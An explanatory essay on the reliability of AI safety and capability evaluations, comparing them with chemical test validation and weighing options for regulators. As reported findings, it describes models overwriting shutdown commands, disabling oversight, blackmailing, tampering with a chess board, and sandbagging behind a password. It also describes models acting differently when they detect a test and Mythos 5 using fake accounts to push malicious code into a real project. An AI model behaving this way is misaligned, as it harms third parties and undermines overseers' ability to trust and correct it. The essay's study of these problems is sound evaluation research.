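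Test results can mislead when different versions of a model share a name. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was nearly true of an early version, which some testers had used, but not of the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners.

### When the best models get full marks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Several of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were saturated, which hid a difference between the two models.

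A benchmark can saturate well below 100% because some questions are faulty or impossible. In the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, models try to take control of a program through each of 898 known flaws. Its developers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so a seemingly mediocre score of 60% would be close to the maximum.

Evaluators respond by writing harder tests, which cost more to build and mark. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Timing just one person on a task that long takes more than three working days. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding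 and optimisation tasks, so comparing models with those people now reveals less about the limits of the models' abilities.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Readers can allow for many of these problems if the developer explains what it did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and research. Developers should:

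- explain which threat the test relates to, and give a sample question with an answer
- describe how they wrote the marking scheme and checked the marks
- name the exact model version, the safeguards that were switched on and the elicitation methods
- report how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is
- compare the model with people, or explain why they did not

The item on safeguards is there because a developer can make a model look harmless by testing it only with its safeguards on.

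STREAM also asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. A developer that commits to these criteria before testing will find it harder to explain away an alarming score. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement over what the results meant. If the details could help an attacker, the developer can instead show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

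The standard covers the quality of the report, not the test, so a developer could complete every item for a contaminated benchmark. It also offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) fills some of that gap with 33 guidelines. It would require a *p*-value below 0.005 for a new causal claim, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than 1 in 200 trials.

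The clearest benefit in the laboratory trial would fail that test. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with language models completed the cell culture task, compared with 63% of those without them (*p* = 0.025). A strict threshold helps avoid false discoveries, but in safety testing it also makes a real danger easier to miss.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

An imperfect test can still show that a model has a dangerous skill, and that can be enough reason to take precautions. If a model writes working attack code for a flaw in a real browser, and the evaluators have checked that it did not copy the answer, the developer can act without knowing how many attacks would follow. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview before outsiders could tell how large the model's practical advantage was. Epoch AI later judged that wide access to such models would probably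 lead to many more successful attacks unless people patched software much faster, so the caution was reasonable even though part of the evidence was unclear.

Safeguards on biology questions block some legitimate scientists. METR still advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to build and companies can reduce the number of wrongly refused questions as they use the safeguards.

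When models scored below biologists on benchmarks, it was reasonable to conclude that they could not give a novice expert help. Models now outscore the experts, so the same benchmarks can no longer rule out that danger. The laboratory trial shows that a high score does not establish the danger either.

If a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, that is weak evidence that it is safe, because the elicitation may have been poor or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Even with perfect elicitation, if a model fails 100 independent attempts at an attack, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. At 3%, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

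METR's essay proposes running large uplift trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is in the same range as some leading biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four more than a year. Companies would still release models between trials and tighten the safeguards later if a trial found dangerous uplift. Tightening them later works only if the developer keeps control of the model, because it cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

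## How well do tests of alignment predict a model's behaviour?

If a model passes a hacking test, evaluators know that it can hack. Alignment evaluators want to know what a model will choose to do, but they can observe its choices only in situations they construct. For example, they might give an AI agent a routine job, leave a password somewhere it shouldn't look, and record whether it uses the password. If it rarely does, the developer may conclude that the model will also respect its limits when customers give it real work.

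*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) names three conditions for predicting a model's behaviour from a test. The test must be large enough to separate a real effect from chance. Its situations must resemble those of real use. A pass must also reflect a general property of the model, since a model may have learned only to pass that test.

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, describes 2,300 sessions with Claude Mythos Preview, based on about 1,150 written scenarios. In each session, one model plays the users and the tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A separate model then scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions, such as honesty.

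No fixed rule converts such scores into a risk rating. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees but describes the company's risk ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes".

### What counts as scheming?

Many alignment researchers study "scheming", which they define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that this combines the claims that a model has a goal people would not want, pursues it without being instructed to, and hides what it is doing. Scheming may also involve the model knowing that it is an AI system and trying to influence its own training.

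An experiment can provide evidence that a model disobeys instructions without providing evidence that it has a hidden goal. In one study, researchers gave models maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. These models disobeyed, but they may only have been trying to finish the problems, which would not require a hidden goal.

Definitions are a common weakness of safety tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 38% grounded their definitions in an established framework. An established definition can still be wrong, but using one makes it easier to tell whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. About 81% of the benchmarks tested only for risks that their designers had specified in advance, and two looked for unforeseen risks. The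 review covers every kind of safety benchmark, including tests for toxic language, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment evaluations.

### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, recorded her most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

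The psychologist Herb Terrace began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim, but he documented every exchange and analysed the records statistically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: researchers rely on striking anecdotes, use too few control conditions, and don't specify clearly what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. They also object to language that attributes human motives to a model without good reason. In one experiment, researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that "nothing else matters", then reported that it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The model may have been following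 its instructions too literally.

Defenders of the research rightly answer that a single well-documented case is enough to show that a model can behave harmfully. If a model blackmails somebody, the victim suffers whether or not the model has anything like a human motive. Summerfield and colleagues themselves give reasons why scheming is possible in principle. Their criticism is strongest against claims about how often models misbehave and why, the claims a regulator would need in order to predict behaviour in real use.

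### Scenarios and wording

Researchers often build a motive and an opportunity for misbehaviour into a test scenario. In one study, a model managing a stock portfolio received an email about the company's poor results and then an illegal insider tip. In another, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and in some runs it blackmailed him. This is a sensible way to look for rare behaviour, which could take years to occur naturally. But the percentage of runs in which a model misbehaves depends on how much pressure the researchers put on it.

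A model's behaviour also depends on how a prompt is worded. Models playing chess against a powerful program sometimes altered the board in their own favour, and did so more often when told they could not win by normal play. Kaur cites research showing that a model can respond safely to one form of a request and unsafely to another with the same meaning. An official test with fixed wording would give repeatable results, but those results might hold only for that wording.

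Evaluators can infer little about harm from even an accurate failure rate unless they know how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the frequency of the relevant requests in real conversations. By their figures, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Because real users made the second kind of request about 120 times as often, the model would fail to refuse requests for sexual content about 800 times as often as requests about self-harm. Evaluators rarely have a frequency for the scenarios in alignment tests, such as a model discovering that its developer plans to replace it.

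### Models that grade other models

People cannot read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators use another model as the judge. Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the result when misconduct is rare. Suppose 1% of 2,300 sessions contain misconduct, and the judge flags 90% of those sessions and 2% of the rest. It will flag about 21 sessions with misconduct and 46 without, giving a measured rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. A model that never misbehaved would still have a measured rate of about 2%.

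Evaluators can estimate these errors by having people mark a sample of transcripts, but people also have to infer why the model acted as it did, often from the reasoning it writes before it answers. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to an exam question. The models often changed their answer because of the hint but mentioned it in their reasoning only 20–30% of the time, so a judge who relied on that reasoning would usually have missed the cause.

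### When a test reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI accidentally obtained some evidence of what models do when their actions have real consequences. Its hacking tests required models to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and it had deliberately given them internet access. UK AISI (2026) reported that an agent went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI (2026).

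The previous month, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than most earlier Claude models'. It had also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The assessment identified the right kind of misbehaviour, but a reader could not have predicted from it that the model would go out of bounds in a fifth of this test's runs. Nor can that figure be used to predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the task was to hack and the evaluators had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking.

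UK AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

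Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. This is sensible because a model can wrongly believe it is in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into a real website because it had the same name as a fictional company in their test.

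Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious as these four. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access. To calculate a meaningful rate, Anthropic would need to know how many runs gave the model an opportunity to break into a real system.

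### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it infers that nobody can get hurt. Developers increasingly report that their models recognise tests. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Details such as inconsistent responses from a simulated tool can reveal that a scenario is a test.

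UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure, with a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases tested. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

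Anthropic's own figures are lower. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. The share was higher in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as tests of whether a model resists shutdown.

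For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator examined each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored how much the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its behaviour. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that this awareness had affected a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

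These numbers do not form a trend, because they come from different tests and measure different things. A model that suspects a test may dismiss the idea and behave as usual. It might also behave the same way in tests and real work if it were equally suspicious in both. A test becomes misleading when the model can distinguish it from real work and behaves differently as a result. To find out whether this happens, evaluators need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work, and how it behaves when it does not suspect one.

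Anthropic's 43% figure measures only how often evaluation awareness affected a choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. It calls the ideal "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves consistently whether or not it believes it is being tested.

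### Why did Mythos 5.2 do so much better in the sandbox?

Anthropic tests whether its models stay within a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. The company weakened the sandbox so that a model could get around its restrictions. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

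A fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be due to chance unless Anthropic used very few scenarios, so the newer model behaves much better in this test. It may have become more inclined to respect its limits, or better at recognising when someone is checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI had already disagreed about which of these explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5.

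Mythos 5.2 could score much better than Mythos 5 and still be twice as likely to break the limits when it doesn't suspect a test. As a rough calculation, suppose it suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios and always respected the limits in those. If it broke them in 39% of the remaining scenarios, as Mythos 5 did overall, its total rate would be 1.6% (0.04 × 0.39). To reach the observed 3.1%, it would have to break them in about 78% of the remaining scenarios.

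Those assumptions are extreme, and the 96% figure comes from a different organisation's tests. Some evidence also suggests that awareness is not the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox as Mythos 5.2, although awareness affected its choices less often in Anthropic's audit. Anthropic had also found significant awareness in Mythos 5, which still broke the limits in 39% of scenarios. In the July incident, Mythos 5 justified attacking people partly by its belief that they were simulated.

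Better training is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the fall, but the sandbox score cannot show how much. Evaluators could learn more by making some scenarios more obviously artificial than others and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They would also need to know whether the developer had trained the model on similar scenarios, since that could improve its score more than its behaviour elsewhere.

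### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a model goes through 300 trials with no bad outcomes. If its true rate of bad outcomes were 1% and the trials were independent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives this upper limit approximately, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 clean trials.

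A model that fails in just under 1% of tasks could still cause nearly 10,000 bad outcomes a day if users gave it a million such tasks daily. The upper limit that tests place on the failure rate also applies only to situations like those tested. If no trial included a password the model could misuse, we can't tell from the results how often it would misuse one.

The trials must also be independent, and alignment trials often are not. Evaluators might get 300 trials by running 30 scenarios ten times each. If the model does the same thing every time a scenario is repeated, they have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%. Evaluation awareness can make the problem much worse. If a model recognises all 300 trials as tests and has one settled way of behaving in tests, the trials are mostly repeated observations of that behaviour.

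Kaur argues that clean results are still useful when the harm is fairly common. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests. A model is about 14 times as likely to pass all of them if its failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. But a model with a failure rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all as one with a rate of 0.1%, so evaluators learn very little about which of those rates is correct. Many of the worst outcomes may be rarer still.

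A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can be more informative than a larger test. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that provokes harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One clean run, in which the model does nothing harmful, is as informative as about 4,400 clean responses on an ordinary benchmark where unsafe models misbehave on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on 0.05%. But if the procedure also provokes harmful behaviour from 90% of safe models, a clean run is no evidence of whether the model is safe. Evaluators can estimate these two percentages only by trying the procedure on models whose tendencies they already know, such as models that researchers have built with hidden behaviours.

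## Could AI evaluations be validated as chemical tests are?

Each step in validating a chemical test has a counterpart for AI evaluations.

| Step for a chemical test | Counterpart for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Define the test and its purpose | State which claim the score should support and how the thing measured could lead to harm |
| Repeat it in one laboratory | Run every task several times with the same settings |
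| Transfer it to other laboratories and hold a ring trial | Have several institutes run one fixed protocol on the same models |
| Compare it with reference results | Run it on models whose dangers researchers already know |
| Set the applicability domain | State which models and uses the test works for |
| Submit it to independent review | Show outside scientists all the data, including failed runs |

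Evaluators could carry out most of these steps now. They have the most trouble finding reference results and setting the applicability domain.

### Stating what the test is for

The developer of a chemical test must explain how its measurement relates to the harm of concern. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network of AI institutes agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. But the members left open whether an evaluation also needs a "risk model", a theory of how the measured characteristic could lead to real-world harm. Without one, it is hard to say which reference results would count for or against the test.

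A chemical test also needs a rule for classifying a reading as "harmful" or "safe". No universal pass mark exists for applications built on AI models, according to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). It suggests treating some failures as unacceptable however rare they are, or comparing a system with its earlier versions or with people. A comparison with an earlier version can show that a system has become worse, but not that either version is safe.

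### Repeating the test

Repeats matter because a model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In hacking tests that the network ran in 2025, one model had mixed results over ten attempts on 45 of 79 tasks, and another on 39. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that the uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five repeats would therefore be a reasonable minimum for a similar test. The tests for fraud and data leaks in the same exercise used only one run for each model and language.

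### The joint testing exercises

The network's three joint exercises are the closest that several governments have come to jointly running ring trials for AI. They were meant mainly to improve evaluation methods rather than to rate the models.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the model's answers and limited the length of its reasoning. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

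The institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team put extra work into its instructions and scored 82.7, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. To close that gap, the institutes would have to agree whether the test should measure the model's best performance or its performance with basic instructions, a choice that better software would not settle.

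This exercise was closer to the transfer stage of a chemical validation than to a ring trial, because the institutes changed their procedures after seeing the results. That was sensible for a pilot, but the final agreement on GSM8K does not show how closely a fourth institute would match those results using only the written protocol.

Nine members took part in the second exercise, in the months up to February 2025. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and bypassing a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia each ran independent tests in one. Most of the others translated prompts or judged the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

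In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the Japanese team reported that annotators could see which model had written an answer and how an automatic judge had marked it. Ring trial organisers code their samples to prevent such information from influencing results. The paper also describes a French and an English annotator who gave different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection. The two annotators disagreed about how much detail would make the answer usable.

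The same nine members tested AI agents in the third exercise, which they published in July 2025. Singapore ran the main tests for fraud and data leaks. Two judge models disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

Three members, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, ran the hacking tests on two open models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office's part. All three ran a common baseline, and then each changed different settings, such as the tools available or the randomness of the model's output. Most of the settings made little difference, but more randomness lowered one model's scores. Harrill wants developers of chemical tests to make a similar check before a ring trial, by looking for the steps where a small deviation changes the result.

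The logs also revealed faults in the benchmark. One task referred to a file as encrypt.txt when it was named encrypt.py, and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files and failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Another laboratory would have given its models the same wrong file name, so close agreement between laboratories would not have revealed the error.

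### Singapore and South Korea test the same agents

A later exercise came closer to a ring trial. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes each ran the same 12 scenarios on the same three models, ten times per scenario (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The scenarios were routine jobs such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. The institutes scored whether the agent did the job correctly and whether it kept sensitive information safe.

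They built their test environments separately. These are the results for the six scenarios that the Korean institute designed:

| Model | Correctness criteria met, Singapore's run | Correctness criteria met, Korea's run | Safety criteria met, Singapore's run | Safety criteria met, Korea's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 83.8% |
| B | 93.5% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| C | 89.7% | 74.2% | 84.6% | 80.2% |

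Both institutes ranked the models in the same order for safety, but Model A came last for correctness in Singapore and first in Korea. On the six scenarios from Singapore, both institutes found Model B the safest but disagreed about which model came second. Model B completed 58% of those runs without error in Singapore and 35% in Korea. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred trials, although this was the largest gap among six such comparisons.

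The institutes deliberately kept several differences. They simulated the user differently, Korea connected some agents to live services where Singapore used imitations, and they limited run length differently. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs of the Korean scenarios because they hit the limit, which may have raised its scores, while Korea excluded none. The exercise therefore shows how much results can vary when two competent teams build the same test from a shared description, whereas a ring trial would show how much they vary when both teams follow one protocol.

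Both institutes also used the same model as the judge and as the simulated user, so they would not have noticed an error that it made in both places. But they had people check a tenth of the transcripts, and the judge agreed with them on 99.3% of criteria in one set and 95.6% in the other, far better than in the network's third exercise. The tasks and models were different, but part of the improvement probably came from narrower questions. The institutes asked whether an email disclosed an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information".

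### Uplift studies and incidents as reference results

A benchmark has predictive capacity if it correctly identifies the models that help people do harm. Uplift studies could supply the reference results to check it against, but the 2025 laboratory trial showed that such studies can be slow and imprecise. Participants in that trial could also use several models, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

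Suppose researchers run two such trials a year, as METR proposes, and after some years have found five models that give dangerous help. Even if a benchmark had flagged all five in advance, its sensitivity could be as low as 55%, because a test with that sensitivity has a 5% chance of flagging all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Researchers would also need trials of harmless models to estimate the benchmark's false alarm rate.

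Incidents after release are closer to the harm that regulators care about. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after deployment and to draw on incidents and real-world use. But the response to a test can distort the incident record. If a test flags ten models and developers restrict access to them all, there may be no incidents. A simple count would then record ten false alarms, even if the restrictions had prevented the harm. Models that pass also reach more users, so they have more chances to be involved in an incident.

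Incidents are more useful as reference results when harms are frequent and modest. A developer could run the Singaporean and Korean scenarios on its agents, then check whether the agents that leaked most in the test also leaked most in real work. It would not have to wait for a disaster, but it would need access to customers' records, with privacy safeguards.

### Models with a planted behaviour

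AI researchers can also create a reference subject by training a model to have a hidden behaviour. Investigators who do not know which model has the behaviour then try to identify that model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using models trained to sandbag, or conceal what they can do.

One team trained five models. Two sandbagged, underperforming on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless decoys. The team could check the reference results by using the password, because a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with it on at least one test. The team could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

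The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure activity inside the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three decoys. In a toxicologist's terms, the sensitivity was 50% and the specificity was zero. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They identified the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

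The investigators' methods had mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models, although they missed one sandbagging model there too. As in a chemical ring trial, the results depend on how difficult the samples are.

An earlier blinded experiment by Marks and colleagues, also from 2025, inspired this one. It did not include harmless models, so it could show whether investigators found a hidden behaviour, but not how often they would report one that didn't exist. This limitation matters because such false alarms accounted for most of the investigators' mistakes in the later experiment.

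Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate error rates. To show with 95% confidence that a method's sensitivity is at least 90%, investigators would have to test about 30 sandbaggers and catch every one. Those models would also have to differ from one another, whereas both sandbaggers in the main experiment came from the same version of Llama.

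A planted behaviour may not resemble one that arises on its own in training. A model trained directly to underperform does not need to reason about it, so its written reasoning may contain no clue. A model that worked out the strategy itself might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal the strategy, or harder, because it could adapt to the investigators' methods. Until researchers have confirmed natural cases for comparison, success with planted behaviours is only indirect evidence that a method would find natural ones.

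In the experiment, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved the decoys too, so it couldn't reliably identify sandbaggers. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do could train every model this way, without knowing which ones are sandbagging.

### Does a validated test work on the next model?

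Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions evaluated, and that evaluators should reassess a model when its developer updates it. This stops people from relying on an old result, but the test itself may also stop working on the new version.

In the third joint exercise, for example, the smaller of the two agents passed the data leak tests more often in Farsi than in English, by 8 percentage points. The Canadian team suspected that the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since it also failed more often to operate its tools. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A test that measures safety well in a capable model could therefore measure incompetence in a weaker one.

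Baek and colleagues partly dealt with this by marking a safety question "not applicable" when the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked anything. In Korea's run of its own scenarios, 19% of the safety questions for Model C were not applicable. Counting those as passes would have made the model look safer than the evidence justified.

The pace of AI development makes validation harder. A chemical guideline takes roughly three to eight years from proposal to approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 were about five months apart, yet they behaved very differently in the company's sandbox test. At that pace, between 7 and 19 new versions would appear before a guideline was approved. The test might also become too easy by then. The institutes acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated when they used them in 2024.

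Toxicologists assessed the skin allergy test on laboratory-grown skin against fixed targets, a shortcut they could take because the test resembled one already validated. AI evaluators could similarly keep a set of reference models and try each new edition of a benchmark on them, which might take days instead of years. But the set would consist of existing models, so a good result would not show that the benchmark works on a model more capable than any of them.

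### How a model differs from a chemical

Publishing a test does not change how a chemical reacts to it, so toxicologists can print the whole protocol and the list of reference chemicals for anyone to check. AI evaluators have to weigh that openness against contamination, because models can learn from published questions. But if evaluators keep the questions secret, fewer people can spot a mistake such as a wrong file name. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency, with exceptions for sensitive details such as data sets on weapons or hacking.

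In a chemical trial, coding the samples only has to keep the technicians from knowing what they are testing. An AI evaluator must also keep the model from recognising the test. In one of the Korean scenarios, an agent that could not open a flight-booking site concluded that it was in a test environment and invented the reservation details. A chemical also stays the same substance, whereas a developer can update or withdraw a model before anyone repeats the test.

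In other ways, AI models are much easier to work with. Laboratories can run exact copies of an open model, while rats differ in strain, age and diet. If the copies get different scores, the cause must be the procedure or chance. Evaluators can also record everything the model writes and does. The three institutes in the first joint exercise traced the cause of their disagreement within about two months, whereas the EPA spent years on the unexplained readings in its hormone test.

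Unlike some chemical tests, an AI test can be repeated without using animals, although it takes computing time. When evaluators replace a benchmark, they can run the old and new versions on the same older models, if someone has kept those models. They can then work out whether a change in scores came from the models or the test.

### What evaluators could do now

The joint exercises involved several laboratories but had no reference results on danger. The sandbagging experiment did have reference results, but only one team of investigators took part. Evaluators could combine the two designs without any scientific advance. One institute could train several dozen models, some with a planted behaviour and some as decoys, and send them, labelled only by code, to at least three other institutes with a fixed protocol. It would withhold the passwords until every laboratory had submitted its verdicts.

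The participants would agree beforehand on what counts as detection and on how to report failures. The institutes in the 2024 pilot discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. A panel with no stake in the test could then review the whole file, as it would for a chemical test.

Such a trial would produce error rates for planted behaviours in models of roughly the same ability. To apply those rates to behaviours that nobody planted, researchers would need confirmed natural cases or a better understanding of how such behaviours arise. They would also need a way to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this in its output, and a way to predict how a test will perform on a more capable model. For the rarest and most serious harms, direct reference results would require the harm to happen, so evaluators will have to validate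 the earlier steps separately and rely on argument for the rest.

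## Should regulators standardize now, wait, or fix something other than the test?

No AI safety evaluation has yet gone through the full validation that the OECD asks of a new chemical test. A regulator can standardize an evaluation anyway, wait for a better one, or leave the choice of evaluation open and regulate the reports, the evaluators or the products.

### The case for standardizing now

With so little agreement on what makes an evaluation good, developers can strategically choose tests that make them look good. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) make this point in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, even though they are critical of how governments use evaluations. A single official test would prevent this and let regulators compare developers.

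An official test would also set a minimum that careless developers would have to meet. Small companies could follow it instead of devising their own tests, a point Amanda Craig Deckard, a policy director at Microsoft, makes in the company's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI website, adds that shared evaluations could reduce costs for companies operating across borders, even if only some countries made them compulsory. The post is referring to mature evaluations, though, and if the shared test were poor, every country using it would make the same mistake.

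Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs an AI company, makes one of the more concrete proposals. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), he calls for the federal AI standards centre to publish a set of tests alongside the classified hacking benchmark, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing synthetic material to its source. He wants the results to show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured.

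Taylor would introduce the tests through government purchasing. Federal agencies would ask suppliers which limits they had checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has run a similar scheme for cryptographic products since 1995. Taylor suggests piloting this in a few programmes, which would make a bad test easier to withdraw.

Some people object that public tests show adversaries what to evade, but Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal systems are also public and that people trust them for that reason. The comparison is limited because publishing a good encryption algorithm does not weaken it as long as the keys stay secret, whereas a model trained on published test questions can score better without becoming safer. Cryptography therefore supports publishing the test methods more than it supports publishing the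 questions.

The argument from comparability also has a problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attempts to provoke harmful answers from AI models, states that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Suppose two developers test their models with the same 500 harmful requests, but one has trained its model to refuse those particular requests. That model's better score does not show that it is safer. Conversely, people can compare readings from a kitchen scale and a weighbridge, even though the two work differently, because each is valid for the things it weighs.

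### How scientists arrived at reliable thermometers

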